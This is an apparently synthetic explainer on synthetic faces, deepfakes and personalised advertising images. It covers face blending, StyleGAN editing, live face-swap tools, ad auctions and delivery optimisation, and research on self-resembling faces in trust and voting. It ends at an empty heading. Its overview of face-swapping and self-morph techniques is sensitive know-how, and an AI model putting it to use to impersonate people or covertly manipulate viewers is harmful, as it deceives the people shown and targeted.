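# Synthetic faces and personalised images in persuasion, deception and advertising

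## Synthetic people, tailored images and how online advertisements reach viewers

Synthetic faces are pictures of people that software has invented or altered. Personalised images are pictures that someone has made or altered to suit a particular viewer. Both now appear in ordinary advertising. Ticketmaster has run Facebook advertisements in which an AI-generated family in team colours goes to a big game. Many of them share a template and a slogan but show different families and teams. *The Future of Advertising Is AI Generated Ads*, from the technology site 404 Media, recounts how one of the site's reporters was browsing Facebook and saw a family in blue hats, apparently on its way to baseball's World Series. The reporter found the other families only by searching Facebook's public library of advertisements. Someone in another city could have seen a different family on the same day, and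 neither viewer would have had much reason to suspect that a second version existed.

The reporter guessed, reasonably, that location, demographics and past behaviour determined who saw which family. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Ticketmaster picked a family for each audience or Facebook's software did, and the two possibilities involve quite different mechanisms.

### Deepfakes, synthetic identities and personalised images

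The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate material made with face-swapping software. Researchers have since broadened its meaning in several ways. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, gathered 659 academic papers that define the term and sorted the definitions by what happens to the identity of the person in the picture. Of these papers, 628 (95%) covered replacing one person's identity with another's, 60 (9%) covered changing a person who stays recognisable, such as by altering their age or expression, and 39 (6%) covered inventing a person. Some papers fell into more than one group. The researchers used a language model for most of the sorting and reviewed by hand the 120 papers where its reasoning did not match its answer, so the smaller percentages are approximate.

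Here, a **deepfake** is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. It uses that person's **likeness**, meaning their recognisable appearance or voice. A **synthetic identity** is an invented person presented as real, with a generated face and often a name and a history. The Ticketmaster families are a borderline case because their faces are synthetic, but Ticketmaster gives them no names and barely presents them as real. A **personalised image** is made or altered to suit one viewer or a narrow group, using data about them.

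These terms overlap, because the first two describe who is in the picture and the third describes whom the picture is for. It helps to keep apart three things that software can do with a face:

- It can invent one. No real person's likeness is at stake, but a viewer may come to believe in somebody who does not exist.
- It can copy a real one, and put words or actions to it that the owner never chose.
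- It can adjust one to its viewer. This may involve no false statement at all. What the viewer lacks is the knowledge that the face would have looked different to somebody else.

The last of these is narrower than the "modification" that Liu and colleagues counted. Software that ages a portrait by twenty years modifies it, but the result is a personalised image only if the face's new age was chosen using data about the viewer. A single picture can also combine operations. A **self-morph**, which blends a stranger's face with the viewer's own, both copies the viewer's features and adjusts the stranger's face to the viewer.

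### How software makes and changes faces

Blending two photographs is the oldest of the techniques, and it needs no modern AI. Software first marks the same points on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the line of the jaw. It then computes a compromise position for each point. If *w* is the weight given to the viewer's face, the rule is

blended position = (1 − *w*) × stranger's position + *w* × viewer's position

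Suppose the outer corner of the left eye sits 200 pixels from the edge in the stranger's photograph and 220 in the viewer's. With a weight of 0.4, the blended corner sits at 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 220 = 208. The program then cuts each photograph into small triangles between the points, stretches them until both faces fit the blended shape, and mixes the colours pixel by pixel in the same proportion. Because of the stretching, the result looks like one person rather than a double exposure with two pairs of eyes. At low weights, that person looks mostly like the stranger.

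Synthetic faces are produced by neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts using examples. One long-standing design, the generative adversarial network, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator classifies pictures as real photographs or the generator's output. Each network adjusts in response to its errors until the generator's faces pass for photographs. StyleGAN, a family of such systems from the chip company Nvidia, turns a list of 512 numbers into a headshot of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, showing a person who does not exist, although the network learned from pictures of real people.

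A different list of numbers gives a different face, and small changes to the network's internal values give small changes to the face, so faces can be edited in a controlled way. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, used this to test how Facebook handles advertisements with different people in them. They generated 50,000 random faces with StyleGAN 2 and saved the network's internal values for each one, 18 layers of 512 numbers. A separate face-analysis program estimated the apparent age, gender and race of every face. They then used regression (a statistical method for finding which quantities move together) to find which combination of internal values rose as the faces looked older, or more female, or Black rather than white. Moving a face's internal values in the direction found for age makes the same "person"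 look older while clothing, pose and background stay nearly fixed.

The team made 100 pictures from five starting faces, showing each face in every combination of five age groups, two genders and two races. Control over these traits was good but imperfect. Changing a face from male to female also tended to make its smile more pronounced, an association that could have come from the training photographs or from the program that labelled them. Anyone who compares reactions to two such faces has to allow for such side effects.

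The same editing works on a photograph of a real person, but the software must first find the internal values that would make the generator reproduce the photograph, a step called inversion. It then adjusts those values to make the desired edit. Early methods could produce a faithful copy or an editable one, but not both; according to Liu and colleagues, newer methods do both fairly well. In face swapping, one part of the system extracts what makes the source face recognisable, another keeps the pose, expression and lighting of the target picture, and a third combines them. Swaps are harder to do well when the head is at an extreme angle or an object is in front of the face, and a trained observer can recognise some swaps by visible edges or mismatched lighting.

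Many current image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, each guided by a written description. A description alone is a poor way to create a consistent character, because two requests for a smiling woman of forty will usually produce two different women. Modern systems therefore accept reference images along with the text. The model converts the reference face into numbers and uses them throughout the generation, so that the face matches the reference while the text determines the clothes and setting. An older method was to train the model further on a few photographs of one person.

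This ability has moved quickly from research into consumer products. In 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced Movie Gen, a video system that could preserve a person's identity from an uploaded picture in clips of up to 16 seconds, according to VentureBeat's *Meta is entering the AI video wars with powerful Movie Gen*. In July 2026 the company added an image model, Muse Image, to its chatbot. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* describes a model that edits precisely and composes a picture from several references. Meta (2026) promotes uses such as a one-tap preset that shows people how they would look with a fashionable hairstyle. In October 2025, Liu and colleagues judged diffusion models better suited to stylised pictures than to photorealistic faces, though they noted that newer work was closing the gap. That reservation now looks dated, and users no longer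 have to train a model to show the same invented person in many different settings.

Image generators can also make pictures of real people. When Meta launched Muse Image on July 7, it let people generate pictures from public Instagram accounts, and the feature was on by default for account holders. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to opt out. On July 10 Meta said the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). The withdrawal removed one convenient way to use other people's likenesses, but a model that accepts photographs as input will work on any photograph a user has.

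Software that alters a face on live video has to work quickly, with about 33 milliseconds for each frame at 30 frames a second. In that time it finds the face, tracks a set of points on it and fits a flexible mesh over them. A simple filter then bends the mesh, for example to enlarge the eyes or narrow the jaw. A more complex one passes the face through a small neural network trained to make a single change, such as smoothing the skin or adding years. A live face swap replaces the person's features with someone else's at this stage. The program then blends the new face into the frame and evens out differences between frames, because viewers notice flicker first. A "virtual camera" can feed the result into a video call as if it came from the webcam, so the other party never receives the original.

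Liu and colleagues report that the face-swapping methods that produce the steadiest video need a lot of computation, which limits their live use. But lighter methods already run live. One example is Deep-Live-Cam, a free program that attracted wide attention in 2024. It swaps in a face from a single photograph and runs on a home computer with a good graphics card.

### Targeting, the auction and delivery optimisation

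Cheap variants of a face matter more because different people see different ones. On the large platforms, the advertiser chooses a target audience, and the platform then decides who within that audience sees each advertisement.

**Targeting** is the advertiser's choice of who may be shown an advertisement. As Kaplan and colleagues describe the process, an advertiser uploads the "creative" (the text, pictures, video and link), selects an audience, and sets a budget and an objective such as clicks or sales. The two main ways to select an audience are to combine attributes that the platform has recorded or inferred, for example women aged 30 to 45 who are interested in running, and to supply a list of particular people. Meta calls the second kind a Custom Audience, and lets advertisers build one from customer lists, website or app visits, or past engagement on Facebook.

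Targeting only makes people eligible. Whenever someone is browsing and a space for an advertisement comes free, the platform holds an automatic auction among all the advertisements whose audience includes that person. The highest bid does not necessarily win. For Facebook, Kaplan and colleagues give the quantity that decides the auction as

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

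The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the desired action. Facebook's software usually sets it for the advertiser, to spread the budget over the campaign. The estimated action rate is the platform's machine-learning estimate of the probability that this particular viewer will take that action. Ad quality reflects whether the advertisement looks like a scam or clickbait or contains poor images. Meta's current *Bidding overview* follows the same logic. It describes an "effective bid" that depends on the bid amount, the bidding strategy and the probability of getting the result. The formula explains how the auction is built, but outsiders cannot use it to forecast a given outcome because they cannot see the prediction model or the size of the quality term.

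Suppose an advertiser makes two versions of an advertisement that differ only in the face, targets both at the same people, and bids $5 per click for each. For one viewer, the platform predicts a 2% chance of a click with the first face and a 1% chance with the second. A rival's advertisement is worth $0.07. For simplicity, ad quality is zero.

| Advertisement | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Total value |
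|---|---|---|---|
| First face | $5 | 2% | $0.10 |
| Second face | $5 | 1% | $0.05 |
| Rival | – | – | $0.07 |

The first face wins, so this viewer sees only that one. The second would have lost even if the advertiser had never made the first, because it needs a predicted click rate above 1.4% to beat the rival. For another viewer the predictions might be reversed, and that person would see only the second face. Small differences in taste are enough for this to happen, because an auction has one winner and a gap of one percentage point in the prediction can determine whether a viewer sees a face. In practice the predictions and the rivals change from moment to moment, and a viewer may well see both faces over several weeks.

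This automated choice of which targeted people see an advertisement is called **delivery optimisation**. In the example, the advertiser did not ask for the two viewers to be treated differently, and nobody at the platform decided that they should be. Advertisers routinely give the system options to choose from, and Meta advises them to place several advertisements with different images in one set for this purpose. Afterwards they receive totals and breakdowns by age, gender and location, but typically no list of who saw which version. Kaplan and colleagues found that the apparent age, gender and race of the person pictured can by themselves shift who sees an advertisement, and they note press reports that scammers rely on the same optimisation to find likely victims.

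Limiting how advertisers target an audience does not limit how the platform chooses which members of that audience see the advertisement. After a 2018 lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, credit and job advertisements by characteristics such as age and gender. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a broader target audience gives the delivery system more people to choose from, and so more influence over who sees the advertisement.

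Commercial pressure has pushed the same way. In 2021 Apple began to restrict the tracking that had let Meta follow people from an advertisement to a purchase, which made hand-picked audiences less effective. Meta responded with Advantage+, a set of automated campaign tools. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country, pictures and text, and the system decides who sees which version. The system treats most audience choices as suggestions, and only location and minimum age are hard limits in practice. The 2022 version for online shops could automatically test up to 150 combinations of creative material. Before the ranking, a system called Andromeda cuts tens of millions of candidate advertisements to a few thousand while the page loads. A version cut at this stage never reaches the comparison in the table.

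Since October 2026, advertisers have also been able to match pictures to viewers themselves, by attaching an age range and a gender to each image or video in a campaign through Meta's programming interface. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers creative targeting for ads*, quotes Meta's examples, which include retirement-planning videos for people aged 50 to 65 and pictures of women's sweaters for women, and notes that the feature could misfire with people shopping for gifts. Meta's examples concern products, but an advertiser could presumably use the same setting for faces, and show a model of about sixty to people of about that age.

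The methods described so far choose among versions that exist before the viewer arrives, but Meta has described going further. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Aims To Fully Automate Advertising With AI By 2026* relays a 2025 Wall Street Journal report of a plan to let brands supply a product picture and a budget and have AI make and target the whole advertisement by the end of 2026. Different people would see different versions in real time, depending on factors such as location. In the example given in eWeek's *Meta to Fully Automate Ad Creation in 'Redefinition’ of Industry, Says Zuckerberg*, someone in a snowy region sees a car climbing a mountain road, while someone in a city sees it driving through downtown streets. Parts of the plan have arrived. Hale's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026) describes a platform, announced that June, that needs only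 context and guidance from the advertiser. Meta's updated creation tools also generate several variations of an advertisement to find the best fit. Muse Image is due to reach advertisers through Advantage+ as well, according to AdNews' *Meta launches Muse Image generation model* (2026). Selecting among many prepared versions is established practice. Generating a new face for one person as the page loads is technically plausible, but there is much less evidence of it in everyday advertising.

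### Three terms for reading the evidence

A **filter bubble** is a state in which automated selection shows a person mostly content that fits their predicted tastes and that others don't see. The two viewers in the auction example illustrate this on a very small scale. Whether such differences amount to a filter bubble depends on how consistently the system sorts people and how much else they see.

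Advertising trials usually report a **click-through rate**, the share of an advertisement's showings that lead to a click. These rates are low, so relative changes can make small effects sound large. For example, a rise from 1.0% to 1.2% is a 20% improvement, but it adds only two clicks per thousand showings.

Psychology experiments more often report **Cohen's d**, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If one group rates a face 4.6 for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, another rates an altered version 4.3, and the standard deviation is 1.5, d is 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen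 person from the second about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the alteration made no difference.

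## Why a tailored face might persuade, and why it might fail

Matching faces to viewers helps an advertiser only if the match changes how viewers respond. Psychologists have several theories about why it might, most of them older than the technology. The theories overlap, but some of their predictions differ, so experiments can distinguish between them.

### Familiarity and kinship

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that people come to like things just by encountering them repeatedly, which he called the mere-exposure effect. Few faces are as familiar to people as their own, so a stranger with some of the viewer's features might seem vaguely familiar and therefore more likeable. Repeated exposure could also make an invented spokeswoman more likeable if she appears in all of a brand's advertisements, even without blending the viewer's features into her face.

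The effect may be less dependable for faces than its fame suggests. Young (2022), in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with about 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw 24 faces, some more often than others, and then rated how much they thought they would like each of 48 people. Repetition made no difference to the ratings, though participants did prefer younger faces, which shows that the method could detect differences in liking. *Headlines win elections*, a study of voting for fictitious candidates, reports that about ten presentations tend to produce a reliable effect, but that the effect has reversed for some kinds of material, especially after thirty or more presentations.

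A more ambitious theory is that people unconsciously take facial resemblance as a sign of family. It starts from Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton, under which evolution favours helping a relative when

*r* > *c* / *b*

Here *r* is the degree of kinship (0.5 for full siblings, 0.125 for first cousins), *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the relative. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 4, *r* must exceed 0.25, so selection favours helping a full sibling but not a first cousin. People who could recognise close kin would have had an advantage, and they might have evolved to use a face's resemblance to their own as one cue. If so, a self-morph would exploit that cue.

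Giang, Bell and Buchner (2012), in *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?*, doubt that evolution would have produced such a mechanism. People already know their relatives from growing up with them and from what others tell them. Resemblance would add useful information mainly when paternity was in doubt, and the researchers put misattributed paternity in Western societies at about 1%. They also object to the design of the most successful experiments, by Lisa DeBruine. Her participants chose the most trustworthy of several versions of one averaged face, and because the versions differed only in whom they resembled, participants could judge only by resemblance. When Giang and colleagues blended participants' faces with those of real strangers and used the blends in a game played for money, resemblance had no effect on investment, liking or trust.

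Unlike simple familiarity, the kinship theory predicts that resemblance should help where favouring family makes sense and hurt where it would encourage inbreeding. DeBruine and Jones, in *Context-Specific Responses to Self-Resembling Faces*, report that resemblance made people behave more generously but lowered their judgements of sexual attractiveness. If they are right, a self-morph might help sell life insurance but weaken a perfume advertisement.

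*Startling similarity*, a study of how people process faces like their own, raises two further complications. People tend to think well of anything connected with themselves, which could explain a preference for self-morphs without kinship. They also see more of themselves in someone who has behaved trustworthily, so a survey that finds viewers trusting the spokespeople they think they resemble is weak evidence that resemblance creates trust. A better test would include faces blended with a close friend's, because a familiarity explanation predicts that these would also do well and a kinship explanation does not.

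An advertiser can create resemblance without blending faces, by choosing a model of the viewer's age, sex and ethnicity. Swinburne (2022) quotes the marketing researcher Colin Campbell as saying that abundant research shows people respond better to advertisements with people like them.

### Attractiveness and attention

The halo effect is the tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated virtues such as intelligence or honesty. It gives advertisers a reason to alter faces, but a weaker reason to tailor them, because tailoring helps only to the extent that people differ in which faces they find attractive. If everyone agreed, the best strategy would be to show everybody the same face.

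A more direct argument for tailoring is that people may give more attention to what concerns them. In *Tracking users' visual attention and responses to personalized advertising*, an eye-tracking experiment with 93 people, participants looked longer at personalised banner advertisements than at others. Lazarov (2026), in *Your world, Your ads*, a master's thesis on deepfake advertising, notes that the difference was greatest when people were busy with a demanding task. This matters to advertisers because most people who see an online advertisement are trying to do something else. But looking longer at an advertisement doesn't necessarily persuade viewers, and it gives them more time to notice that something is odd.

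### Why viewers might resist

Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that people learn what advertisers want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. They described a "change of meaning" in which people respond differently to something once they recognise it as a tactic. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* gives the example of Instagram influencers, whose followers first took their posts for recommendations from a friend, but saw them as attempts to sell after learning about sponsorship. A viewer might reinterpret a friendly face in the same way if she discovers that an advertiser chose it because it resembles her own.

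But she has to discover it first. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of textbook notes, cites work by Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani (2000) in which people's inferences about persuasive motives depended on how readily such motives came to mind and how much mental capacity they had to spare. Someone scrolling through a feed may have little to spare, and if she sees only one picture, she has no other version to compare it with. Lazarov describes a Facebook campaign in which the retailer Zalando used deepfake technology to create 290,000 versions, with the model Cara Delevingne naming different towns. A viewer who heard the name of her own small town could have taken it for a coincidence or become suspicious.

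Viewers may also object to tailoring that involves no deception, because it shows them how much the advertiser knows. McCombs School of Business' *Digital Targeting Creeps Out Customers* reports three studies with 1,800 participants in total, in which perceptions of ambiguity and surveillance explained 75% of reported discomfort. In a study of thousands of online campaigns, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found that advertisements matched to a web page's content worked badly when they were also visually obtrusive. *Online ads can get too close for comfort says new study* (2010) attributes this to viewers' feeling that the advertiser was invading their privacy. Some psychologists call this resistance reactance, the urge to push back when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom to choose.

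A tailored face might also disturb the viewer. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that almost-human figures can be more disturbing than plainly artificial ones, a dip in comfort now known as the uncanny valley. A self-morph that contains too much of the viewer could have a similar effect, because she would see her own features on someone else's head. Blends can come close to this point without most people noticing. Giang and colleagues gave the participant's face a weight of 40%, and only two of their 66 students recognised themselves.

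### A curve that rises and then falls

Together these theories suggest that a little tailoring helps and a lot of it hurts. A simple model shows what this requires. Let *t* be the degree of tailoring, from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible). Suppose the benefit grows in proportion to *t*, while resistance grows with its square, because viewers barely notice slight tailoring but react strongly when it becomes obvious:

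net effect = *at* − *kt*²

The net effect is greatest at *t* = *a*/(2*k*) and returns to zero at *t* = *a*/*k*. With invented values of *a* = 4 and *k* = 5, the best degree of tailoring is 0.4, and anything above 0.8 is worse than no tailoring. If resistance is weak enough, the peak lies beyond the maximum degree of tailoring, so more tailoring always increases the net effect.

The fall may be sudden for one person, since people either recognise their own face or they don't. But different people will recognise themselves at different points, so the average over many viewers can still change gradually.

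The prediction that a moderate level of tailoring works best is plausible but hard to disprove, because a researcher who finds no effect can always say that the tailoring was too weak or too strong. A fair test needs at least three levels of tailoring that differ in nothing else, and ideally the researchers should predict the peak in advance. Lazarov cites studies that found a middle level worked best, but they concerned details such as names and locations rather than faces. The Advertising Research Foundation (ARF) summarises a study that reports the same pattern for AI-generated faces resembling the consumer. However, participants in *Discriminating Males and Unpredictable Females* trusted faces with different degrees of self-resemblance about equally.

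An advertising platform could try several strengths of tailoring and keep whichever earned the most clicks. If clicks fall when people feel uneasy, this would tend to bring the platform close to the most effective strength for each group of viewers, even if the question remained unsettled.

### Campbell and colleagues on synthetic advertising

In 2021, Campbell, Plangger and colleagues proposed a framework for how consumers respond to all forms of manipulated advertising. They called the most sophisticated form "synthetic ads", in which software produces or modifies the content automatically. In Lazarov's account, advertisers began with analogue methods such as make-up, moved to digital retouching, and now have deepfakes and similar tools. Each advance makes advertisements look more real and gives their makers more creative freedom. Viewers are then less aware that parts of an advertisement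 are false, whether those parts are claims about the product, other claims or the scene itself, so the advertisement should be more persuasive.

Lazarov points out that the framework does not include personalisation, although its authors considered it an important opportunity. Better software can hide that a picture is fake, which should let advertisers tailor more heavily before viewers resist. But it cannot hide that the person in the picture looks like the viewer, and greater realism might make the resemblance more unsettling. The framework therefore deals better with resistance to fakery than with resistance to surveillance. Lazarov's own experiment, with 133 people, found no benefit from tailored deepfakes for an unknown brand.

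In *How Deepfakes and Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape the Advertising Industry*, Campbell, Plangger and colleagues (2022) expected advertisements made for a "segment of one". A national drugstore chain, for instance, could show the viewer's local branch and customers similar to the viewer in age, sex, ethnicity and family structure. People whom advertising rarely depicts might see themselves in it more often. These are informed forecasts rather than measurements, based on the researchers' own expertise, the trade press and two years of conversations with practitioners. They also expected a backlash against channels that carry manipulated advertisements. And they foresaw that a brand could come to mean different things to different customers because the advertisements they had seen were so different, which gives advertisers their own reason to limit the variation.

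In the Swinburne article, Campbell imagined advertisements that "skip the model entirely" and show the viewer wearing the clothes, though he thought this might be too intimidating for many people. His co-author Sean Sands suggested that some brands may prefer obvious fakes, because consumers seem more forgiving of plainly virtual influencers. Sands's suggestion partly conflicts with the framework, in which more realism should generally be more persuasive.

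### The filter-bubble argument

Another advantage the 2022 paper lists is that creative teams can take a message that might offend some people and send it only to those likely to appreciate it. Critics of personalisation would see a danger in this. In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser argued that people were ending up in filter bubbles and could not tell what they were missing. He wrote mainly about news and search results, but the argument extends to pictures.

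Competitors, journalists and regulators see the same billboard as everyone else, so a misleading or demeaning picture is likely to reach someone who will complain. If an advertiser shows each group a different picture, the people who would object to one may never see it. Public ad libraries partly solve this problem, but only if someone searches them.

Delivery optimisation could also reinforce its own early choices. If two faces would each earn clicks from 2% of some group, and the system shows each face 50 times, each has about a 36% chance of getting no clicks (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). If one face gets none and the other gets two, a system that always picks the face with the better record will show only the second. Further showings will bring that face's estimated rate down from 4% towards the true 2%, but the other's will stay at zero because nobody sees it. Systems that keep trying neglected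 faces avoid the worst of this. If the mere-exposure effect applies to faces, viewers would also grow fonder of the faces they keep seeing, and their clicks would appear to confirm the system's choice. This second effect is much more speculative.

A common reply to Pariser is that people's media diets are more mixed than he assumes. People watch television, talk to colleagues and visit several websites, so any one platform controls only part of what they see. This is a good answer to the fear that people will lose touch with other views or other kinds of people, but a weaker one to the worry about scrutiny, because someone can read a dozen newspapers and never see the advertisement her neighbour saw. Campbell and colleagues also hoped that personalised advertisements would be easier to trace, making it harder for fraudsters to stay anonymous.

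### What would count against each theory

A null result counts against a theory only if the experiment could have found the effect. Giang and colleagues calculated that their experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A much smaller effect could have gone undetected and still be large enough to change the outcome of an advertising auction.

| Theory | Prediction | What would count against it |
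|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Blends with any well-known face are more likeable, including a friend's | Repetition leaves liking unchanged, or only the viewer's own face helps |
| Kinship | Self-morphs gain trust but lose sexual appeal | Trust does not rise, or sexual appeal rises as well |
| Halo effect | More attractive faces help with most viewers, tailored or not | Attractive faces earn no extra credit for honesty or intelligence |
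| Self-relevance | Viewers look longer at tailored pictures | Tailored and untailored pictures get equal attention |
| Persuasion knowledge | Tailoring works less well on viewers who recognise it | Viewers who recognise the tactic respond just as favourably |
| Intrusion and uncanniness | Closer tailoring causes more discomfort, which lowers response | Discomfort does not increase, or makes no difference to choices |
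| Rise and fall | A middle level beats both weak and strong tailoring | Response stays flat or keeps rising over a wide range of levels |
| Campbell and colleagues' framework | More realistic fakes make viewers less aware of falsity and so persuade better | Obvious fakes persuade equally well |
| Filter bubble | Groups consistently see different faces and rarely meet the other versions | Groups see similar mixtures, or often come across each other's versions |

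## Experiments that blend the viewer's own face into an advertisement or candidate

This line of research began in 2002, when Lisa DeBruine, then at McMaster University in Canada, had students play a trust game. The first player in such a game can take a modest, certain payoff or leave the decision to a partner, who may share a larger sum fairly or keep most of it. The students saw a picture of each supposed partner, and some of the pictures were self-morphs, which contained the student's own features. McMaster Daily News' *Facing the truth* reports that in more than two out of three cases students trusted partners who resembled them, but they trusted unfamiliar partners only half the time. Another 24 students, whose own features were in none of the pictures, saw the same faces and showed no such difference, so the self-morphs did not simply happen to look more honest than the other pictures.

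The size of the effect is very uncertain. Scienceverse's *Kinship and Prosocial Behaviour Postregistration* reanalyses DeBruine's data and gives an interval of 0.021 to 0.979 for the number of extra trusting moves that each student made towards self-morphs. The data are therefore reasonably consistent with anything from almost no extra trust to almost one extra move per student. For returning a partner's trust, the interval runs from −0.509 to 0.426, so there is no sign that resemblance made students fairer once a partner had trusted them. Scienceverse counts the original hypothesis as corroborated, but under a lenient rule. It treats 0.2 extra moves as the smallest difference that matters, yet requires only that the top of the interval be above 0.2 and the bottom above zero.

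Richter, Tiddeman and Haun (2016), in *Social Preference in Preschoolers*, report a similar preference among five-year-olds, who were drawn to possible playmates who looked subtly like themselves when they knew nothing else about them. In *Discriminating Males and Unpredictable Females*, adults trusted self-resembling faces clearly more than faces that resembled someone else. But the gap grew only because trust in the other faces fell as they took on more of another person's individual features. Resemblance therefore seems to prevent the wariness people feel towards a distinctive stranger more than it adds trust. An advertiser might be happy with either effect, but a self-morph would work better than a bland, average face only if resemblance added trust.

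### Candidates with some of the voter's features

In *Facial Similarity between Voters and Candidates Causes Influence* (2008), Jeremy Bailenson, Shanto Iyengar, Nick Yee and Nathan Collins applied the idea to politics in three experiments. Their blends were 60% candidate and 40% voter. For comparison, they blended the candidate with a different voter's face in the same proportions. Blending tends to make any face more symmetrical, and therefore more attractive, so comparing the blends with unaltered photographs would not have separated the effect of resemblance from the effect of blending.

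One experiment, run during the 2006 race for governor of Florida, used the two candidates, Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, whom voters in other states hardly knew. Seventy-three people finished it, rating the candidates on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Candidates whose pictures included some of the voter's own face averaged 56.1, against 45.8 for those whose pictures included someone else's. A ten-point gap is large for such a slight change to a picture, and would correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.5 if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points.

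The researchers had also tried the method on George W. Bush and John Kerry, a week before the 2004 presidential election. The self-morph made almost no difference overall. They found an effect among independents and people with weak party loyalties, but none among strong partisans. This makes sense, since people who have already chosen a candidate are less likely to be swayed by his face. Still, an effect found in only part of a sample is weaker evidence than one found in the whole, because researchers can divide voters in many ways and some divisions will produce a difference by chance.

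In the remaining experiment, voters judged possible contenders for the 2008 presidential election who differed in party, policy positions, how well known they were, and whose face the researchers had blended into theirs. Party and policy easily outweighed facial similarity, which counted mainly for unfamiliar candidates.

The three experiments suggest that a face matters most when the viewer has little other information. This was truer of the Florida candidates than of Bush and Kerry, and it would also be true of a spokesperson in an advertisement, whom viewers have usually never seen before. But an advertisement also contains a product, a price and often a familiar brand, which could weaken the face's effect much as party did.

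No participant in the three experiments guessed that the researchers had used the participant's own face. Bailenson has also reported a backlash when people do detect it. The experiments could not measure the strength of that backlash, but it would limit how far a campaign could use the technique. If a journalist noticed the blend and reported it, voters who had never recognised it themselves might also resent it.

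### Tiger Woods, George W. Bush and the role of familiarity

In *A Tiger and a President*, Tanner and Maeng (2012) blended strangers' faces with those of celebrities to separate familiarity from resemblance, because celebrities' faces are familiar to most people but resemble few of them.

Researchers showed 109 undergraduates a face made from 65% of a stock-photo model and 35% of another man. The other man was the golfer Tiger Woods for some students and a man of similar age and attractiveness for the rest. On a scale from −5 to +5, students rated the Woods blend 1.75 for trustworthiness and the other blend 0.95. The reported test statistic implies an effect size (d) of about 0.4. In each group, 22% said the face reminded them of someone, but nobody named Woods. In a smaller follow-up, 35 business students liked the Woods blend more and tended to trust it more, but did not think it looked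 more athletic.

A second study, with 179 students, used George W. Bush and added the model's unaltered photograph as a comparison. The Bush blend scored 2.16, the unaltered photograph 1.27 and the blend with an unknown man 1.30, so blending by itself had no effect on trust. Students' views of Bush's own trustworthiness were almost unrelated to their ratings of the blend (a correlation of 0.07). Tanner and Maeng conclude that viewers get a vague sense of whether someone is good or bad to be near, without access to their specific beliefs about that person. They speculate that Bush, though divisive, gave a good impression because people associate him with the presidency.

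They then tested for that vague sense more directly in an online experiment, where people solved anagrams printed beneath one of the two blends. Those who saw the Bush blend took an average of 14.2 seconds to solve words connected with approaching something, such as "adventure", while those who saw the other blend took 16.9. For unrelated words, the times were nearly equal, at 15.2 and 15.1 seconds. If the Bush blend had merely been easier to look at, people would probably have solved both kinds of word faster.

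In their last study, 319 students rated how likely they would be to buy from a salesman whose picture contained 35% of either Woods's face or an unknown man's. The first 167 students took part in September 2009 and the others in December, when a scandal about Woods happened to be dominating the news.

| Salesman blended with | September 2009 | December 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger Woods | 1.46 | −0.11 |
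| Unknown man | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The Woods blend was the same picture in both months, so its shape and expression cannot explain the fall in its rating. The other salesman's rating hardly changed, so a general change in students' mood is an unlikely explanation. But the penalty in December (1.13 points) was much larger than the advantage in September (0.42), so the result is better evidence that a disliked celebrity can hurt a salesman than that a liked one can help him. Each of these studies also used only one or two blends, and another picture of Woods or another unknown man might have given different numbers.

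DeBruine had earlier made similar blends with celebrities, including Ben Affleck and Sarah Michelle Gellar, but trust rose only when the face resembled the player, according to McMaster Daily News. This would fit Tanner and Maeng's theory if her students felt lukewarm about those actors, because in that theory familiarity helps only when people think well of the person. DeBruine's finding that resemblance lowers sexual attractiveness is harder for the theory to explain. The University of Aberdeen's *Trustworthy not lustworthy* reports that students turned against the lookalikes most strongly when choosing someone for a single date or a one-night stand, though none noticed their own features in the faces. If people simply felt good about their own faces, resemblance should have helped there too. Tanner and Maeng do not claim to have ruled out a separate effect of similarity, and both effects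 may exist.

If Tanner and Maeng are right about the main mechanism, self-morphs should work on people who think well of themselves and could backfire on those who don't. Advertisers could also use a blend with a popular celebrity for everyone, which would be cheaper because it wouldn't require a picture of each viewer. Tanner and Maeng point out that the law is unclear, because celebrities own the rights to their image but may not be able to assert them over a third of a face that nobody recognises. The scandal shows another drawback, since an advertiser who secretly used a celebrity's face would also be harmed by the celebrity's disgrace and might never work out why sales had fallen.

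### Three experiments on hiring, disclosure and trust

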